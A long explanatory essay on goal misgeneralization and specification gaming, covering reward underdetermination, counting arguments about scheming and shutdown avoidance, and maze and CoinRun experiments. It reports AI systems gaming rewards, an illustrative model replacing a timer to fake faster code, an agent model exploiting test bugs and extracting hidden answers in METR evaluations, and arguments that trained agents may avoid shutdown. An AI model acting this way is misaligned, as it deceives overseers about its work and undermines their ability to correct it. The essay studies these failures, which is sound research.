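Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition doesn't make it more complicated than green, because what counts as simple depends on one's language. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green after) would have to define our "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) offers a sensible partial answer, which is that anyone who picks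 basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) adds that green things look alike to us because noticing them was useful to our ancestors. A neural network lacks this evolutionary history, and what it learns easily depends on its architecture and earlier training.

Grue also shows a weakness in premise 2. A developer can rule out "go to the wall" by moving the coin, but she can't rule out "go to the coin in the levels used for training, and to the wall in all others", because any level she adds becomes one of the levels used for training. Some rival like this fits any finite training, so premise 2 is always true of some proxy. But few people worry that emeralds will turn blue, and the existence of such a rival is likewise a poor reason to expect a system to follow it.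 A proxy is worth worrying about if a system might actually learn it.

Saul Kripke drew a stranger doubt from Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) presents a version in which you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5, and every sum you had done before fits both operations. Goodman's riddle is about which predictions to make, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

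You might reply that you were already disposed to say 125. The sceptic will ask how you know your disposition was for plus rather than quus for numbers you have never added. Kripke's response, as Barman and colleagues report it, is that an answer counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of correction, and that no inner fact makes it correct. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) traces this view to Wittgenstein's observation that, if following a rule only meant interpreting it, any action could fit the rule under some interpretation.

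A developer usually already knows which answer her community accepts. She and her colleagues agree that the honey is safe, which settles the correct answer but does not determine the assistant's output. Barman and colleagues add that other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases with judgments already recorded.

They also tested whether correct answers came from the rule they had supplied. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open language model, a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked it to write out every step. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, it got 90 sums right, but only 24 of those came from carrying out the procedure correctly. The number of correct sums therefore doesn't show which procedure produced them. The result also doesn't show that the model was computing something like quus, since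 it could presumably add before the test and may have reached the other 66 answers by a sound method of its own.

A goal stated in words can also fit more than one concept. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that any stated rule can be interpreted in an unspecifiable number of ways, and that a very capable machine might find a valid interpretation that we would not approve of.

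### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* work backwards from an agent's observed behaviour to a reward function that would make that behaviour the best available. More than one reward function can fit the same behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's 2016 distinction between two reasons for this.

*Representational* unidentifiability arises because some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, never affect which policy does better. A player acts the same whether the coin is worth 1 or 2, so no behaviour could reveal which it is. *Experimental* unidentifiability, which matters more, arises when the observed behaviour is best under two reward functions that would favour different behaviour in other situations. A player who always runs right may be after the coin or the wall, and the observer has to move the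 coin to find out. So a developer cannot determine what the rewards taught by watching the trained system play its training levels.

People's choices between answers can also fit more than one concept. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who told a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two responses both asked politely for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one, which picked out the two puzzling words. The annotator's written explanation was about tone. The shorter response had asked the user to rephrase in English, which came across as a little snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, one would guess that the annotator wanted more detail, and a reward model trained only on that choice could fit either a preference for detail or one for tone. Bell and colleagues use written explanations like this one, which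 contain information the choices lack, to draw up principles for models.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one in each training situation. For CoinRun, the set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. The set is large because shuffling the values a reward function assigns to situations outside training yields functions that are also in the set.

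Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to argue about shutdown. For example, an agent in a new situation might be able to either shut down or go on to any of nine states that it could revisit indefinitely. For any goal in the set that favours shutting down, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of the nine states produces another goal in the set. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, this new goal favours carrying on. There are nine such swaps, so at least 90 per cent of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. To turn that share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random. They list this assumption among the simplifications that need further study, and critics of such arguments reject it.

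### What varied training can do

A developer can make premise 2 less true by adding levels in which the coin and the wall lead to different actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games, each time on a fixed mix of levels. In two of the games, the agents followed the proxy unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

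The policy may learn less from rare levels than their number suggests, because it may seldom try the right action in them. Suppose the coin-and-wall policy trains on ordinary levels until its weights are 2 and 4, and the developer then adds the 10-in-1,000 levels. In one of those levels z is −2 + 8 = 6, so the policy goes left, towards the coin, about once in 400 attempts. Only 1 level in 100 is of this kind, so the policy collects the reward that would correct it about once in 40,000 levels. Demonstrations would avoid this wait. Deliberate exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries an action it currently rates as poor, would shorten it.

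Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied another remedy, in which an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the coin falls short when the coin has moved, so it gets more of those levels. They proved that a policy within ε of the best under this scheme is also within ε of the best on any other mix of the same levels. Practical versions did better than a fixed mix in most cases, but they too failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, where developers may have thought about it least.

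### The appeal to inductive bias

Many critics would accept all three premises and still expect training to go well. Two rules that earn equal reward are not always equally likely to be learned, as swapping the strengths of the cues showed, and inductive bias may favour the rule the developer intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) concedes the first point, that underdetermination shows only that either goal could result and that inductive biases will typically make one much more likely.

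The bias can go either way, and nobody can tell which from the training rewards. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour.

Networks must generally find natural concepts easier to learn, such as green rather than grue, or they would be useless on anything new. But a proxy can be a natural concept too, such as a wall or "tell people to throw old food away", and the second is also much simpler than food safety. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal in many cases, because proxies can rely on simpler features or supply reward more often. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes how networks also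 pick up some features that people find incomprehensible, so what is natural for a network may not be natural for us. Pretraining on human text probably narrows this difference for language models, but that text is full of proxies too.

Reward models depend on inductive bias in the same way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) pointed out that developers cannot train a reward model on every outcome, and gave an example of an undesirable bias. Many networks extend their predictions in straight lines far from the training data, so the estimated reward would approach plus or minus infinity as inputs became more extreme.

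Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, question whether a system has a definite goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, snapping at dots feeds the frog just as well as snapping at flies, so natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Fodor concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that he wrongly assumed the frog has an exact inner target. On their view, talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour, and training need only produce the right behaviour in the situations the system is likely to meet.

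The frog may have no exact inner target, but the argument about reward doesn't depend on one. It requires only a situation that the developer failed to foresee, in which the two concepts call for different actions. Once the coin has moved, for example, reaching the coin takes different steps from reaching the wall.

### Whether counting goals proves anything

Belrose and Pope mainly criticize an argument from Joe Carlsmith's report on *scheming*, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The argument is that a great many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so, other things equal, we should expect a schemer.

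Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of the counting argument. A network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples, out of about 100 million possible problems. Of all the functions that fit those examples, almost none gets even half of the other problems right. By counting, the network should have failed on new problems, but it generalised. A lack of bad networks doesn't explain this, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on other data, with weights often close to those that ordinary training finds.

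The parody targets the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. A post of May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem with this rule. The paradox concerns the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. If you pick the line's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If you pick a point at random along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, it is 1/2. If you pick the line's midpoint at random within the circle, it is 1/4. The question has no answer until somebody specifies how to draw the line, and a count of goals likewise depends on how one divides them up.

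Defenders of counting, including the researcher Evan Hubinger, reply that the parody is based on counting the wrong things, and that the count should be of settings of a network's weights. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so this count predicts that networks will generalise, though it might also predict that they generalise to goals nobody wanted. A critic in the same exchange asked what counting adds once simplicity determines how much weight each function gets, which seems a fair question.

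In the comments on the 2026 post, another defender argued that almost any way of dividing up the possibilities leaves friendly goals with a tiny share, unless one builds them in. The post's author replied by analogy that very little of the DNA that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but a selection process that reliably produces legs isn't hard to find. The author still thinks counting is some evidence when one knows little else, which is more than Belrose and Pope allow.

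The parody gives good reason to distrust any probability based only on counting, including the 90 per cent in the shutdown argument. It weakens the argument from underdetermination less, because that argument requires only one proxy that the learner might really adopt. Success on new sums of the same length is also weak evidence about how a learner will behave when a coin moves. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different, but a good average can hide the few cases in which a proxy gives the wrong answer.

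A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* drew a more useful lesson from CoinRun, where moving the coin in about 2 per cent of training levels largely stopped the agent from ignoring it. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those levels, and it wasn't obvious beforehand that the agent would avoid them all. The same bias that had led the agent past the coin to the end of the level led it to the coin once training included a few levels where the coin had been moved.

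## Experiments in which correct rewards taught the wrong goal

The agents that ran past the coin had earned a correct reward for every coin they reached in training. Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Two research groups defined the term in 2022. Both separated it from a simple loss of competence, but they distinguished the two differently.

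### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

The definition by Langosco and colleagues applies to reinforcement learning. A policy has undergone goal misgeneralization if, in situations unlike its training, it earns low reward and still behaves more like an agent than like a device. An *agent* here is a policy that acts to achieve some goal, and a *device* is one that follows fixed responses without optimising anything. To compare the two descriptions, take the path τ that the policy follows and compute:

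p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with goal R would take path τ, and η is the prior weight of each goal or device. The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on scripted paths across a 20-by-20 grid. One path went straight to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had since moved. Another wandered at random until it met a memorised route, then followed it. The calculation gave the first path a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and the second about 0.07. In larger games the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out, and it is hard to decide how much weight to give each possible goal. The conclusion that the trained agents described below were pursuing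 a goal is therefore based on observing their behaviour.

*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, defines the term for any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or brief fine-tuning, gets it to do the task well. Its behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

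Whether this definition covers the assistant that tells people to throw away crystallised honey depends on whether it could have answered correctly. If adding "be accurate, even when the food is fine" to its instructions gets it to say that the honey is safe, it had the capability and was using it for something else. If no prompt or brief fine-tuning would get it to answer correctly, it lacks the competence, and on this definition its goal isn't the problem. Langosco and colleagues do not require that the system could have achieved the intended goal, so their definition might cover the assistant even in the second case.

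### A coin, a bad guide and a sum

CoinRun is a side-scrolling game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave agents a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They trained the agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin against the wall at the far right, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They did this consistently across ten training runs with different random starting points. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels prevented most of this behaviour, and higher percentages helped further.

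An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their original agents hit the coin slightly more often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin influenced them a little. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no influence, since making the coin invisible hardly changed the reward. When they trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agents learned to collect it wherever it was. The training levels didn't have to cover every position, as long as the coin was sometimes away from the end of the level.

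The next failure was unplanned. Another DeepMind team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The correct order changed every time, and the agent received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, so the agent learned to follow it and to remember the route after the partner disappeared, although following earned no reward in itself.

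Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. Across 100 test worlds with five spheres each, it did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. This was a loss of competence, and it was much less harmful than following the wrong partner.

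The agent kept following the partner even though its observations included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to notice the mistake. This fits Turner's claim that training on reward needn't produce an agent that pursues reward, although this agent was small and had no knowledge of how its training worked.

The language model case involved no reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for both values before giving the answer. Gopher asked for the right values when a new expression had one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it tended to ask a pointless question before answering. For example, when told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after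 the user replied "6".

Every example included at least one question, so the examples fitted both "find out what you need" and "ask something, then answer". But the prompt also included a description of the task, in which the computer asks for unknown values and gives the result once it has them all. That description covers 6 + 2, which has no unknown values. The pattern in the ten examples still outweighed the description, at least for a 2021 model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

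### How rare the telling cases can be

In the three maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun would not always have been enough. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can cost the agent reward, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The games differed in what separated the proxy from the intended goal:

| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
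|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese somewhere else | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third game, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is a good strategy. With ten keys and three chests, the agent needs only three keys, and collecting the other seven earns it nothing.

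When distinguishing levels are rare, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages close to the best possible score, like the policy that always went to the wall. The adversary described earlier chooses levels by the mouse's *regret*, the best achievable score on a level minus the mouse's score. Under the *minimax expected regret* objective, the best policy is the one whose expected regret is smallest on whatever mixture of levels is worst for it. For the corner-running mouse, the worst mixture contains only levels where the cheese is outside the corner.

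In practice, another program acts as the adversary. It stores levels on which the agent currently has high regret, trains the agent on them, and keeps checking new levels to add to the store. A more elaborate version also creates similar levels by making small random edits to stored ones. Both versions require the best achievable score on each level to calculate regret. The usual estimate is the agent's highest score so far on that level, but the researchers could also compute the exact value because their mazes are simple enough to solve.

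In the corner game, every regret-based method taught the mouse to go to the cheese when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training had needed. The editing version with exact best scores prevented the failure in all three games at every share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. In these tests, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, it prevented the failure even when the starting mixture had no distinguishing levels.

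The estimated scores were unreliable in the game with keys and chests, where the editing version did worse than ordinary training. When a maze has only three chests, an agent rarely gets a high score by luck, so its best score so far is well below the best possible. The program therefore underestimates the agent's regret and skips levels it should choose. Better estimates would help, but exact solutions won't be available for most important tasks.

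I find the approach promising mainly because nobody has to guess the proxy beforehand. A developer who hasn't thought of the corner as a possible proxy can still find out that the agent does badly in certain mazes. But she needs a simulator that can produce those mazes and a reward that stays correct in them.

### One goal after another

Each agent described so far was trained towards a single goal. Language models are trained in several stages, and a later stage may teach something different from an earlier one. Brown and Young studied what then happens to the first goal, using the small mazes with coloured shapes from the first section.

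The researchers trained 12 agents for 3 million steps to reach one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on one of eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. Others trained with a *distractor* in the maze, a second object that had no effect on reward, bringing the total to 298. The 276 test pairs covered 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never earned any agent a reward.

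Training did not require the choices in these pairs to be consistent with one another. An agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, which a single score per object could not capture. The scores described earlier predicted about 90 per cent of the held-back choices, excluding near-ties, so the preferences were mostly consistent. The difference between two objects' scores sets the odds that the agent picks one over the other. If an agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the scores imply that it picks A over C 88 per cent of the time.

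Shape outweighed colour on average, but some shapes and colours had more influence than others. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things and only weakly for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone. The order of the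 stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but made little difference when they did not.

#### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's *latent policy gradient* method is meant to predict all of this from a description of the training. It replaces the 4.8-million-weight network with a toy learner that has ten numbers, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

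1. Describe each object by its features. There are ten in all, four colours and six shapes, and a list φ marks which two the object has.
2. Give the toy learner ten adjustable numbers w, and a fixed table S that controls how quickly each feature is learned and how much learning about one feature spills over to another. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw.
3. Turn values into choices. An object with value v gets weight e^v, reaching nothing gets weight 1, and each outcome's probability is its share of the total.
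4. Simulate the training. Take 100 gradient steps that make reaching the first goal more likely, then continue from the resulting w with the second goal. A bonus for staying uncertain, of strength τ, stops the goal's value from rising past 1/τ.
5. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error, and repeat.

All 298 agents share the same 57 settings, so the method can't simply memorise what each agent likes.

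A simplified version with invented numbers reproduces the main effects. Suppose that features don't spill over into one another, that every feature starts at 0, and that training stops once the goal is worth 3. Suppose also that "cross" is learned twice as fast as "red" or "diamond". The features then end up with these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
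| Red diamond only | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the third row, the agent already values red at 1.5 when the second stage begins. A red cross is therefore worth 1.5 before any training on it, and the agent has to learn only another 1.5. The value of cross rises by 1 and the value of red by 0.5. Cross ends at half its value in the first row because the value already assigned to red left less to learn. Diamond stays at 1.5 because the second stage contains no diamonds.

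The first goal also ends up worth more than the second in both two-stage rows, by 3.5 to 3 and by 4 to 3. A developer who tested the agent on the new goal alone would see it working well, and would discover the old preference only by putting both objects in the same maze.

This changes if the second stage rewards the red cross while a distractor, a red diamond, is in the same maze. In the simplified version, each step now raises the weight on cross in proportion to the chance of missing the goal, and lowers the weight on diamond in proportion to the chance of going to the diamond. Because both objects are red, the weight on red changes only in proportion to the chance of reaching neither. The distractor serves the same purpose as a distinguishing level by directing learning towards the feature that separates the intended object from the other one.

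With its fitted settings, the full method predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7 per cent of cases, again leaving out near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training did so in 77.3 per cent. Excluding attempts that reached neither object lowers these figures to 79.0 and 71.7 per cent. The method also did fairly well on two-stage agents when Brown and Young had fitted it only to single-stage ones. Its average error there, measured as a divergence between predicted and observed choices, was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version without memory and 0.378 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. A version that used both goals but ignored their order scored 0.202, so the order mattered much less than whether there had been an earlier goal.

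These results come from one network design and one training algorithm, with a single training run for each agent. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. That suits coloured shapes, but it would not suit an agent that sought red crosses and avoided all other red objects and all other crosses.

### Whether these agents have goals

Saying that an agent has a goal suggests that it pictures an outcome and works out how to bring it about. None of these experiments shows an agent doing this. *Goal Misgeneralization* uses a definition that doesn't require an agent to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. Langosco and colleagues also note that they have not shown *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained system itself searches for ways to meet some objective.

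The researchers' follow-up test in CoinRun gives more reason to doubt the word "goal". The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or just going right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The training method also uses a second output of the network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not differ significantly depending on whether a coin was visible. The system's actions fitted "go right" and the critic's estimates fitted "get to the wall", but neither fitted "get the coin". It would be odd to say that this system had one true goal, and "go right" could fairly be called a habit.

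One version of the game keys and chests displayed pictures of collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures. This looks more like attraction to anything key-shaped than like a plan for getting keys.

But "habit" is too weak a word for what the maze agents learned. They found their way through new mazes to objects in new places, which no fixed sequence of moves would achieve, and a handful of scores predicted which object they would go to. Describing the agents as having goals is useful because it helps us predict their behaviour in untried mazes. Saying that they are attracted to crosses and to red things would give the same predictions. I don't think the choice of word matters much, provided that nobody infers from "it has a goal" that the agent plans and will protect its plan.

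### From mazes to language models

Little of the detail will carry over to language models, least of all the preference for shape, which Brown and Young attribute to the type of image-processing network they used. The persistence of an earlier goal seems more likely to carry over. It requires only a later stage of training that doesn't contradict the earlier one, and fine-tuning a language model on a new task may easily be such a stage. Brown and Young present frontier systems as the reason for their work but did not test any language model, so this is still a hypothesis.

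There is less direct evidence from language models than the idea's fame suggests. The arithmetic experiment with Gopher worked almost immediately, but Shah's team also tried other ideas that never became good enough to publish. One was that a model accustomed to summarising news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and would then invent facts when summarising an essay that had none. A member of the team later recalled that the model did sometimes make things up, but generally seemed to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal. Under the definitions above, such behaviour doesn't count as having learned the wrong goal.

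The experiments that did produce a wrong goal also needed adjusting. In one of the team's games, agents were supposed to learn to collect shields against monsters and then keep collecting them after the monsters had gone. At first the agents ran away instead, so the team had to make the monsters faster. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They wanted someone to measure how often a feature that stays fixed in training leads to a wrong goal when it changes. Brown and Young's maze experiments come closest to measuring this.

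Work on language models in 2026 bears on the question less directly. Brown and Young cite *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, January 2026), which found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a language model misbehave broadly. This is good evidence that the effects of training spread beyond the cases it covers, but it isn't a clean case of goal misgeneralization, because the narrow task, writing insecure code, was itself bad. The o3 checkpoints that followed the grader's preferences behaved competently in a way nobody had asked for. They aren't a clean case either, because people outside OpenAI can't check whether every reward in that training run was correct.

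It is also uncertain whether the rewards were correct in an older case. A user asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and it gave detailed advice, including switching bar codes and befriending an employee. Shah and colleagues suggest that it was trained mostly on innocent questions, for which an informative answer is also a harmless one, and that it learned to be informative. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may well have rewarded such an answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters would have disagreed among themselves. To classify the failure, we would need to know how they would have scored a polite refusal to the same question.

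## Flawed rewards, and right answers reached for wrong reasons

If OpenAI's raters would have scored the shoplifting advice above a polite refusal, then the reward was at fault, because InstructGPT gave the kind of answer it favoured. *Specification gaming*, which many sources call *reward hacking*, means scoring well on a flawed reward or task specification without doing what the developer intended. The company's raters overrate answers that seem careful, so the kitchen assistant would be gaming its reward if it attached warnings to every answer, sound or not.

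*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes older cases. A boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A robot that had to grasp an object fooled the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. Almost every reward for a practical task leaves something out, so it would help to know which omissions are safe.

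### Proxies that are safe to optimise

Let J_true(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the reward the developer has in mind, and J_proxy(π) the average total it earns under the training reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards *hackable* if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the training reward but makes the result worse. If no such pair exists, a change of policy that raises the training reward can never make the result worse.

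Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a fixed reward for each clean room. The rewards below are listed in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | A change that raises the proxy but lowers the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | From bedroom and kitchen to attic alone: proxy 0 to 1, true reward 2 to 1 |
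| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | From kitchen alone to attic and bedroom: proxy 1 to 2, true reward 3 to 2.5 |

Leaving out the kitchen does no harm in the first row, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy includes. Leaving out both the bedroom and the kitchen does harm, because together they are worth more than the attic. The last two rows differ only in how much the owner cares about the kitchen, which a developer could easily misjudge.

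A robot can earn the maximum reward under an unhackable proxy and still leave work undone. Under the first proxy, it earns the maximum of 2 by cleaning the attic and the bedroom while leaving the kitchen dirty. The definition guarantees only that the owner is never worse off when the robot's score goes up.

Even that guarantee fails once the robot's policy can involve chance, as the policies of trained networks do. With the first proxy, for example, a robot that cleans only the attic, every day, earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Another robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of all days, so it averages 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. The first robot gets the higher proxy reward, although the second does more of what the owner wants.

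Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot may mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same score. A policy's average reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each situation, so we can picture policies as points and a reward function as an arrow pointing towards better ones. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that leave little to chance. For a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that at least two policies on the list behave differently.

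This result shows only that a harmful change exists somewhere among the possible policies. Training may never come near it, so the result doesn't prove that training on an imperfect reward must go wrong. The definition also counts disagreements that nobody should worry about. For example, a reward for clean dishes counts as hackable because it would rank a robot that washed the dishes above one that solved climate change but left them dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes will not stumble on a solution to climate change. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict.

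The theorem also doesn't measure how much the owner loses. A proxy is hackable in the same sense whether it results in one dusty shelf or the loss of her house. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theoretical work on flawed objectives often compares a system with the best possible one, and so can't separate a disappointing result from a disaster. They suggest comparing the result with what would have happened without the system, and with a world stripped of the benefits of past and continuing human effort. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, but the result is still far better than a world without those benefits.

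Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often gaming happens. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues, who built flawed rewards for nine settings and found gaming in five. They also describe training runs in which the true reward rose with the proxy for some time, then collapsed while the proxy kept climbing, so early checks would have been reassuring. They advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy itself before release.

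### An overwritten timer

Gaming overlaps with the failures described earlier, and an example makes the boundaries easier to see. Suppose a developer trains a model to make programs run faster. A script reads a clock before and after running the program and turns the difference into a reward. The model can edit the files that the script uses, and it replaces the clock with one that always shows the same time. The script then records a running time of zero, though the program is no faster.

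The model has scored well without speeding anything up, so this is specification gaming. It is also reward tampering, because the clock is part of the mechanism that computes the reward. A program that starts its calculation in the background and immediately reports that it has finished also games the specification, but it doesn't tamper with the reward. The clock works correctly in that case, and the measurement is wrong only because the script doesn't wait for the calculation to finish.

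Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of gaming and find the distinction somewhat imprecise. A reward function could in principle check whether the model had replaced the clock and penalise that like any other unwanted action. The distinction still matters for the dispute over what trained systems pursue, because Turner's forecast covers acts directed at the reward signal, not ordinary gaming.

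Whether the overwritten timer is also a case of goal misgeneralization depends on the training history. In the story so far it isn't, because the training reward was wrong. But suppose the model couldn't edit the timer during training, so that only faster programs earned a reward, and it first encounters a timer it can edit after release. Then every training reward was correct. If the model could have made the program faster but replaces the timer instead, it has learned something like "make the measured time small", which fits the definitions of goal misgeneralization. An engineer who found the altered timer could not tell from the file alone which history had produced it, and the right fix depends on the history. She should correct the training reward if it was wrong; otherwise, she needs to add training situations in which the model can replace the timer but gets no reward for doing so.

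### Reading the scores of a model that cheats

Gaming can also spoil a test that was not used in training. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

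METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software, and its estimate for the model depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

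| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

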